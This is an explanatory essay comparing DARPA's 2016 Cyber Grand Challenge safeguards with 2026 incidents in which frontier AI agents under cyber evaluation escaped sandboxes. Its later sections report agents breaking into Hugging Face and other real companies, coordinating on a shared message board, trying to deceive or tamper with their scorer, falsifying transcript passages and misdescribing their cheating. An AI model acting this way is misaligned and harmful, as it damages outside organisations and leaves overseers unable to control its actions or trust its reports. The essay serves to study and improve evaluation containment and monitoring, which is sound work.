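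These limits let the organisers work out the heaviest load they could face. At most 30 programs were in play at once, and each machine had six opponents, so it could order no more than 1,800 throws in a round, or 12,600 across all seven machines. If every throw ran for its full 15 seconds, the total running time would be 52.5 hours. To fit that into a four-minute round, the referee would have needed to run nearly 800 throws at once, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. Hardware for that load could be bought in advance. The limits also meant that a machine stuck in a loop could waste its own throws without stopping the game.

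The cap of ten also made reliability important. A proof that worked one time in a thousand was nearly worthless, because the machine couldn't keep retrying until it succeeded. DARPA had told competitors that reliability in the final was their responsibility.

### What the organisers thought might go wrong

Teams asked DARPA for a fixed schedule of rounds, and it declined to give one. In answer 168 of its FAQ, DARPA said that it would follow an event plan instead, and listed the risks that might make it turn to that plan:

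- natural disaster
- a coolant leak
- power failure
- a major software fault caused by hostile machine inputs, such as a crash of the DECREE kernel
- overheating
- a threat to the stored record of the event
- other hardware failure, in the organisers' infrastructure or in the competitors' computers
- a software fault in the infrastructure that nobody had yet diagnosed

Most items on the list could happen at any large computing event, but the kernel crash is the only one a competitor could cause by playing. The organisers had built a restricted operating system, put the referee in front of it and capped every throw, yet they still planned for a machine to produce an input that crashed the system.

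DARPA also kept the right to change its defences. When a team asked which version of the kernel the final would use, DARPA replied in answer 177 that no such version "has been specified, exists, or can exist". DARPA could not predict when Linux would receive security fixes, and it planned to keep securing every part of the system "up to and during" the final. It named some of the attacks it wanted to guard against, including ones that exploit weaknesses in memory hardware.

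This meant competitors could not test against the exact system they would face. DARPA promised to keep the seven services and the upload interface the same, but warned that any approach relying on quirks of the kernel or the hardware might fail. The policy also made the final harder to study afterwards. In a mailing-list post, *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, Stortz (2017) complained that the released data included neither the kernel used in the final nor the code that measured the scores, which "prevents a lot of analysis".

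The event plan gave the referees considerable discretion. The infrastructure would pause the game automatically if it detected a problem such as a missing log file, an unreachable computer or an unexpected change to a computer's software, and referees could also pause it by hand. They could then replace hardware, change the competition's software, withdraw a challenge program or discard a round. If they identified an attack on the competition itself, they had to stop play until the programme manager had approved the investigation's findings and the remedy.

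The referees watched the competing systems from outside to avoid interfering with them. They monitored each system's interactions with the upload interface, the fault lights on its hardware and its power consumption, which might well change if the system crashed.

DARPA published a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan before the event and released the text afterwards. Anyone could check that the organisers had not changed the procedures once they knew who was winning.

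The problems during the event were mostly mundane. One of two water pumps failed in round 60, and the referees continued with the other because repairing it would have required a full shutdown. The longest pause lasted about 20 minutes, while they checked whether their own software was causing Mayhem's failure to submit valid attacks. They logged no kernel crashes and no attacks on the competition. That is reassuring, but one day with seven machines, all built by teams that had signed a conduct agreement, is not a demanding test of such defences.

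### Why the AI Cyber Challenge opened the network

DARPA wanted the AIxCC systems to repair software that people depend on, so it could not use DECREE. Such software runs on ordinary operating systems and often needs third-party libraries to compile. The language models were another obstacle to a complete air gap, because teams relied on commercial models that run on their developers' servers and could not host them at the venue.

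The organisers still began cautiously, holding the 2024 semifinal in a tightly constrained sandbox. In *AIxCC recap*, lkmidas (2025), a competitor who went on to the final, writes that neither the team's system nor the competition's infrastructure was mature at that stage, and that the infrastructure was quite different from what came later.

In the 2025 final, each team ran its own cluster, a group of linked computers, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The clusters were on isolated networks, but these networks had openings. A system could reach the competition's interface, the sources of the software it needed for building projects, and the language-model services. The four protections had changed as follows:

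| Protection | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the outside | Physical gap, with data leaving on discs | Isolated cloud networks with permitted connections |
| Operating system | DECREE | Ordinary systems running real C and Java projects |
| Way of acting | Uploads to the referee | Submissions to the competition's interface |
| Limits | Time, memory and number of throws | Time for each challenge, and budgets for computing and language models |

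Only the third row is nearly the same in both columns. In AIxCC, still only what a system submitted counted. The changes in the other rows made the contest more realistic, but each also added something that someone had to guard.

For example, without the connection for building software, a system could not have compiled many of the projects that made the contest worth holding. But a package server holds files written by strangers, which the organisers have to trust or check. They also have to consider whether a system could find something there that spoils the test, such as a newer version of the project with the flaw already fixed.

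The connection to the language models is harder to guard. Organisers can easily restrict a system to one approved address, but it is much harder to tell whether the text sent there contains only what it should. The replies are also a risk, because the system acts on them. In 2016 the organisers could let data out on discs because the machines needed no reply, whereas an AIxCC system needed one from outside every time it queried a model, thousands of times over six days.

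The move to the cloud also changed how the organisers could enforce autonomy. In Las Vegas, nobody could help a machine once the cable was removed, and anyone could check this by looking through the glass. In the cloud, the organisers had to stop teams from intervening by controlling accounts and connections. Outsiders cannot check these controls by eye, and a wrong setting can undo them.

An attack on a DECREE program was useless outside the contest. Giving up DECREE removed that protection, and no network rule could restore it, because a proof against a flaw in a real library may work wherever that library is installed. A proof against a flaw that the organisers planted poses no danger outside the test, but a proof against a zero-day has to be protected until the maintainers have a fix.

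Accepting weaker isolation to test on real software was probably worth it for DARPA, because success on small programs for an artificial operating system could not show whether a machine could handle Wireshark's millions of lines of code. The same gaps in isolation are riskier with a general agent, as testers learned in 2026 when frontier models reached real companies' systems during evaluations.

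## Checking that competitors did not attack the referee

Isolation keeps a system's effects inside the test, but an isolated system can still win unfairly by tampering with the computer that keeps score. An integrity check is meant to establish whether a competitor earned its result within the rules or got it by attacking or deceiving the referee.

The CGC's design made such tampering a real possibility. The competing machines could act only through the referee, so the referee had to run their files on its own computers. It set aside separate computers for each team to run the team's programs, apply its filter rules and launch its rivals' attacks. A file that took control of one of these computers might have been able to change the score without reaching the outside world.

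The organisers assumed that a competitor might attack the referee. In a talk about the contest, Thompson and Vidas said that the competitors included some of the best hackers, and that such people routinely try to subvert the contests they enter. The prize pool of up to $6.75 million was also public money. Thompson and Vidas (2018) write that the government wanted to be confident the winners had earned their prizes, and that the teams deserved evidence that everyone had followed the rules. Those rules prohibited attacks on the contest's infrastructure, and DARPA could disqualify anyone who violated "the spirit of the competition", but it still needed a way to detect violations.

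One precaution was to keep the scoring code secret. When a team asked to see it, DARPA replied that no existing technology could guarantee the integrity of code that an adversary could study. It instead published the scoring formula and let teams try the scoring system in practice events, where they could still catch some mistakes. After the first event, a team called FuzzBomb reported scores that looked wrong, and DARPA found that an error had inflated the results of several replacement programs.

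### The CGC Monitor

The main safeguard was the CGC Monitor, which ran the machines' submissions (replacement programs, proofs of vulnerability and filter rules) in a simulation and tracked what each one did to the operating system. The Monitor was Thompson's main job on the contest.

The Monitor used Simics, software that simulates a whole computer so that an operating system can run on it as if on real hardware. According to Intel, which makes Simics, each simulation contained three computers on two networks. One launched the proofs, one applied the filter rules and one ran the challenge programs. The scored rounds ran separately on physical machines, so the monitoring could not slow the programs down, which the contest would have penalised.

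All the monitoring code ran outside the simulated computers. The simulator paused and reported whenever certain events occurred, so a program that took over a simulated computer would have had no monitor there to switch off. From outside, however, a computer is just a processor and a large amount of memory. For the Monitor to identify the running program, Thompson had to work out how the operating system organised its internal records, for 32-bit and 64-bit versions of both Linux and FreeBSD, another free operating system.

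While a competitor's file was running, the Monitor watched the kernel for four signs of compromise:

- the kernel returning to a place in its code that did not match an earlier call
- a change to the tables that control which memory each program can use
- a change to a program's credentials, such as its user identity
- the kernel running code that it had no reason to run at that moment

The first two checks were practical only in a simulator, because ordinary hardware can't monitor every return in a kernel or all the memory that holds those tables. For the last check, the researchers went through the kernel by hand to identify the code that should not run.

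A competitor's file had no legitimate reason to cause any of these four effects, so the Monitor could flag any of them as suspicious without determining the file's purpose. Intel says that a generic monitor would have been pointless, because the researchers had to know exactly how this particular system behaved. DECREE's short list of system calls probably made their job easier.

The vetting took many thousands of simulated runs on 32 servers during the competition. Intel says that hundreds ran at once and that one server could handle six, which would make 192 if all the servers had the same capacity. Thompson also used the simulator to run successful attacks backwards and identify the flaws they exploited, and found that half of the attacks had not worked as the programs' authors intended.

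The Monitor found no attempt to subvert the infrastructure. This is good evidence against any attack that would have produced one of the four signs in the simulation, but weaker evidence against attacks the researchers had not foreseen or that a program launched only on the real machines.

Programs in the final did behave differently on different machines. *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) describes a decoy flaw that one finalist put into most of its replacement programs. The flaw was unreachable on the contest's own infrastructure but easy to reach on other platforms, such as a rival's analysis copy of the contest environment. Some rivals abandoned working proofs to attack the decoy. The decoy also hurt the finalist that used it, because the code that chose between the two behaviours seems to have had a bug that repeatedly crashed the programs.

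The decoy was a trap for rivals, but the Monitor was also an instrumented copy of the contest environment. A program that could recognise the copy might have behaved well there and attacked the real infrastructure. DARPA knew of this kind of risk and listed "execution divergence attacks" among the threats it wanted to guard against. Because the Monitor modelled an Intel processor in detail, a program would have had fewer differences to detect, but some would have remained.

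### Holding the organisers to their plans

The teams also needed reasons to trust DARPA, which set the rules and ran the scoring. DARPA barred its employees, its support contractors and members of their households from entering, along with anyone it paid to work on the contest. It answered questions only in public, so no team learned more than the others. For the final, it raised the stage off the floor so no extra network cables could run to the machines, and left the cabling in view.

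DARPA used cryptographic commitments to show whether the organisers had changed their plans after seeing who was winning, which visible cables could not show. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender can't change the contents after handing it over, and nobody else can read them until the sender opens it.

The 2015 qualifier shows why this was useful. A few of its programs were purely diagnostic and would not count towards the ranking. If DARPA had named them beforehand, teams could have ignored them. If it had named them only afterwards, a losing team might have suspected DARPA of excluding the programs that team had done best on. DARPA dealt with this in four steps:

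1. On 22 May 2015, it announced that it would exclude some programs and would prove that it had chosen them in advance. It advised teams to attempt every program.
2. On 2 June, the day before the qualifier, it published the list in encrypted form, as a block of 192 characters that nobody could read without the key.
3. The qualifier took place with the list already fixed.
4. On 20 October, DARPA published the names of the five excluded programs, the key, and a short script for decrypting the block. Anyone could run the script and check that the same five names came out.

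The block on DARPA's question page for the qualifier matches, character for character, the one it later published with the key. DARPA could have cheated only by finding another key that turned the same block into a different but believable list, which is practically impossible because almost every wrong key produces gibberish.

The fingerprint DARPA published for the final's event plan was a digest, a short string calculated from a text with a standard formula. Anyone could check the released plan by calculating its digest again and comparing it with the published one. Changing a single comma in the plan would have given a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) contained digests of the scoring formula and the schedule of challenge programs, so the published digest committed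 DARPA to those too.

A commitment proves that a document has not changed, which is useful only if the document limits what its author can do. The event plan gave the referees freedom and also let the programme manager modify the plan "at the sole discretion" of that office. The programme manager also certified the log of what happened.

Random numbers were a harder problem. Among other things, they determined the secret data that attackers tried to steal and the timing of the checks on each program. The organisers wanted researchers to be able to repeat the game, so they used generators that always produce the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. But anyone who chose the seed, or learned it early, could have predicted the numbers.

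DARPA's solution was to calculate the seed from phrases supplied by all seven teams and by DARPA itself:

seed = H(team 1, phrase 1) XOR … XOR H(team 7, phrase 7) XOR H(DARPA, DARPA's phrase)

Here H is the digest of a name and a phrase, written as a string of 384 ones and zeros. XOR combines two such strings position by position, giving a one where they differ and a zero where they match. Every position in the seed depends on all eight digests, so someone who knows seven of them can't predict the seed without guessing the eighth.

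The order in which people chose their phrases also mattered, because someone who already knew the other seven could have tried phrases until the formula gave a favourable seed. DARPA therefore committed to its own phrase on 10 June 2016, a week before the teams' deadline. It added a random number to the digest of its phrase and published a digest of the result. Publishing the phrase's own digest would have revealed one of the eight terms in the formula. The commitment kept DARPA's phrase secret while the teams chose theirs and prevented DARPA from changing it after seeing them.

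DARPA published the teams' phrases on 3 August, the day before the final. CodeJitsu's was a long string of apparently random characters, ForAllSecure's was a picture made of the letter A, and Shellphish's was "Shell we play a game?" DARPA promised to reveal its own phrase and the random number after the event.

This procedure kept DARPA from choosing the seed, but DARPA could still calculate it as soon as it had all the phrases, about seven weeks before the final. The teams had to trust DARPA not to tell anyone.

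The organisers also worried about Linux, which accepts contributions from around the world. A competitor could have tried to get a weakness into the kernel after DARPA announced the contest, or found an existing one and kept quiet. Thompson and Vidas said that the organisers therefore committed to kernel versions many months in advance, although this made security updates harder to manage. Their account is hard to reconcile with DARPA's statement in June 2016 that no official kernel for the final existed. Perhaps the organisers had chosen a base version but still expected to patch it.

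### Reading what an agent did

With frontier models, testers look for cheating by reading transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a run. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. To study cheating on a larger scale in its cyber evaluations, AISI also used a language model to read each transcript and mark any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope.

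Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, and probed the evaluation software in case it revealed the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence on cheating.

In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

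In the CGC, a deliberate attack on the referee would almost certainly have needed a person to program it in advance. That person's team had signed a conduct agreement and stood to lose a prize. These deterrents don't work the same way on a frontier model, which may attack the referee without anyone having planned it. The Monitor's clean result in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that current models would not attack the referee.

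Deciding what counts as cheating is also harder now. The Monitor had a closed list of forbidden effects, and no honest submission needed to cause any of them. An agent in a cyber evaluation is supposed to break into computers, so whether an action is allowed depends on which computer it attacks and what the task's rules permit. A person or another model has to compare each action with those rules. The agent may also have misunderstood the rules. Even when models acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some of these misunderstandings may have been genuine.

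Asking the models whether they cheated is not reliable, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning they wrote while working was not enough either. They often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Opus 4.7 chose how much reasoning to write and seldom wrote any for the action in question. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the study.

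AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. It estimated how much cheating its automated reviewer misses by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. The test is sensible, but it can't show whether the reviewer would catch kinds of cheating that people also missed, so AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum estimates.

Reviewing a transcript after the run can keep a false result out of a report, but it comes too late to stop the agent from doing harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute added real-time monitoring in the autumn, after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people.

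Both kinds of review depend on how much an agent's actions and reasoning reveal. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This strengthens the case for keeping a short list of forbidden effects where one is still possible. An agent rarely has a legitimate reason to enter the computers that run and score its test, and testers can set alarms on those computers that work whatever the agent writes. Such alarms would not catch an agent that looked up the answer online, so testers would still have to read the transcripts.

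## When frontier models reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The incident prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, and it found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems as early as January. Meta and Google have also confirmed cases. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

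### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that keep released models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion.

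Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch packages from a server inside its research network, much as the AIxCC organisers had let systems reach the software they needed to build projects. The server could reach the internet and had flaws OpenAI did not know about, and from 8 July agents got out through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days.

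Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses AI. The company cut off the intruders on 13 July, announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were involved, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

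OpenAI's first alarm about an attack on its own research systems went off on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

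The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

### Warnings from April to July

Agents had been misusing the package server for months. The earliest sign OpenAI later found dates from 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the server. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not download. OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent kept working on the task and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note on the server asking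 other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A security alert went off on 27 June, the day after agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders investigating that failure found the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its developer about the flaw and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a flaw the repair had not covered.

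OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. This understates the problem, because by 6 July the company had evidence that agents in this evaluation had taken over the server between them and the internet, and it fixed the flaw and carried on. It adds that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the contact between agents. They seem to have treated the takeover as a software flaw to patch, without asking why agents kept looking for such flaws.

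### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so their work did not cover the earlier warnings from training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for its experiments. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text.

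METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

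Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. A task can be impossible without its designers realising, because a flaw that makes a program fail doesn't always give an attacker a way in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and according to METR, this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, partly to learn about the transcript check. As METR understands it,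 OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the agents were looking for the solutions online. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), a study of how test answers leak to models, points out the disagreement and concludes only that isolation can fail against a capable system. METR's version is more convincing because it gives much more detail about what the agents wrote to one another. But METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

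The two accounts also differ on whether the records are reliable. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small passages so that they appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if a log faithfully recorded a command other than the one that ran. Either way, a tester who relies on the transcript alone could be misled, and Angulo and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record of what happened at the boundary.

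### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from the security firm Irregular. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not need to break through a boundary.

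The most serious damage came from an exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

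Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, although the earliest incident dated from April.

The search had also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic reports in its September assessment that it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

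The assessment also corrected Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company mainly blamed the test setup, arguing that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It attributes the behaviour to the models' recklessness and to their biased reasoning, by which it means reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

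The main evidence comes from Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic also edited the evidence at points in the transcript and let the model continue from there. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

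Anthropic used the same method to rerun the transcript in which the research model had decided to stop its attack. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, which makes its original decision a less hopeful sign than Anthropic had suggested in July.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Its findings will be useful because Anthropic assessed its own models, though the company did publish a less flattering conclusion than its first one.

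A case that AISI reported on 4 August had a different origin. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The test was designed without a network boundary, and the only limit was on what the model was allowed to do with the connection.

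### The same layers in 2016 and 2026

The CGC's organisers had faced the same dangers and put something in the way of each.

| Layer | CGC final, 2016 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside network | Physical gap | No direct connection, but a package server that could reach the internet | Open by mistake |
| Contact between systems | Only files that the referee passed on | Separate sandboxes that shared a package server | One agent per run, and no sign of contact |
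| Way of acting | Three kinds of upload, with caps on attacks | General tools, including a command line | General tools, in runs of 10 to 34 hours |
| Response | Written plan, with a halt to play if anyone attacked the contest | Alerts to on-call staff, who could let a run continue | Mostly automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards |

The companies compare worst with DARPA on isolating their tests from outside networks. DARPA's plan required someone to certify the air gap before the final. Anthropic and Irregular could have discovered their mistake in minutes by trying to reach the internet from the test machines. OpenAI's problem was harder to find, because the same check would have shown that the sandboxes were closed. Finding it would have required asking what else the package server was connected to and what would happen if an agent took it over.

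The CGC offers less guidance on contact between systems than the table suggests. The seven machines were opponents, so Mayhem had nothing to gain from helping Xandra, and nobody learned whether the barriers between them would have stopped two machines that tried to cooperate. The agents in ExploitGym had separate tasks but the same scorer, so a trick that worked against it would have helped all of them. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over. The separate sandboxes did not prevent contact, because every agent could write to the same server.

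The largest difference is that a CGC machine could act only through the referee, while ExploitGym had no comparable check on what an agent did before sending the flag to a scorer. OpenAI's models also targeted the test's own machinery. One tried to substitute its own copy of a target program, and on 19 July agents took control of some of the connections to the challenges. Checking every command as strictly as the CGC referee checked uploads would slow a test down, and it would be difficult to do well because many legitimate commands in a hacking test look dangerous.

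The 2016 CGC response plan had advantages that no AI company has in routine testing. The referees had to watch only seven machines for a single day, and DARPA had assembled a staff for the purpose, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. But the CGC plan also required the referees to stop play if they identified an attack on the competition itself, a decision OpenAI had left to its on-call staff. Under such a rule, the ExploitGym run of 27 June would have stopped while somebody found out what the agents were doing on the server.

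Hugging Face's responders tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) discusses this problem and proposes that testers decide before a run who may pause it and who must notify outsiders. It also proposes that they list every tool, credential and outside path available to the agent, and test those paths.

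### Whether an air gap would be enough

An air gap worked in 2016 and would still solve part of the problem now. A physical gap blocks network connections regardless of what the system behind it does, so the July agents could not have reached Hugging Face across one. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

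The CGC's record only weakly supports it, though, because nothing in the final tested the gap. The teams had built their machines for one game. When Mechanical Phish failed to prove a flaw, for instance, it did not look for another way to get the points. The ExploitGym agents did look for other ways, particularly those with impossible tasks. The CGC final therefore doesn't show whether a gap would hold against agents that look for a way out.

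People can also weaken an air gap by making exceptions to it. In 2016 the referees let data out on a USB drive during play, and after the last round someone ran power cables through the wall. Neither seems to have done harm. But that was one carefully staged event, and a company that runs cyber evaluations all year would have many more occasions to make an exception.

Behind an air gap, the agents could still have found one another on a shared server, tampered with the scorer and attacked the other computers on their side of the gap, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. A developer can, at least in principle, run the model behind the gap along with the test, but an outside tester normally reaches the model over a connection to the developer's servers, which leaves an opening like the one AIxCC had.

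There is also a strong argument against returning to the conditions of 2016, which is that they would spoil the test. The CGC could seal its game so tightly because all the software in it was made for DECREE. ExploitGym's tasks involve ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An agent confined to DECREE could not attempt any of them, and an agent without a command line or the ability to install tools would score lower than an attacker could with the same model. Developers would then choose their safeguards based on a score that was too low.

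Testers can use real software without a live connection by copying what an agent will need into the environment beforehand and then disconnecting it. The agent loses only the ability to fetch something unexpected. The drawback is that somebody has to know in advance what the agent will need. The spreadsheet task of 8 May became impossible because OpenAI had blocked the internet and forgotten that the task depended on it. Testers who close the network therefore have to check again that every task can be solved, because unsolvable tasks will give more agents a reason to look for a way out.

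### New rules for testers

Anthropic has turned that check into a rule. At the end of August, it admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal evaluations. It resumed both under a set of practices that it asks every outside tester of models with reduced safeguards to accept, and that it says it also follows internally.

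By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They must confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and monitor every run as it happens.

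One practice Anthropic wants is for prompts to tell the model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. The prompts in all four incidents wrongly said the model had no access, which can give a model a reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real. Changing the wording takes little effort and will probably help. Opus 4.7, for example, went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, so Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions among the controls that can certify a result.

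Anthropic also built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. OpenAI used a similar replay to test new monitoring of an internal model that had previously acted outside its limits. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be low in severity. But both companies tested against behaviour they already knew about, so the results are only weak evidence that the monitors would catch new kinds of misconduct.

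Newer models may also need less restraint. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real systems. Even a 30% rate would be far too high to run these models without containment.

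AISI's move to real-time monitoring may also influence other testers, even without formal guidance, since governments rely on the institute's results.

### OpenAI's closed network and halting rules

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package server from the test environment and at first blocked all outbound network access. It stopped training the research model on 25 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked further restrictions to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completed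 tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Until then, safety cases had mostly concerned whether to release a model. The paper applied them to models still in training, which makes sense given that the July prototype was never going to be released.

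The network rule followed on 23 October. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for a company to learn this from its own test than from Hugging Face. But the isolation OpenAI was strengthening still had every kind of hole that mattered in July, and such a test can't prove that the models found them all.

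OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, collects the rules. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. For research jobs, a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

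Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but most of those hours passed before anyone tried to stop the runs. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and on 27 June the staff had seen the message board and decided not to give that order. The more important change may therefore be the procedure for responding to alerts in OpenAI's technical report. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, at any hour in the most severe cases. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

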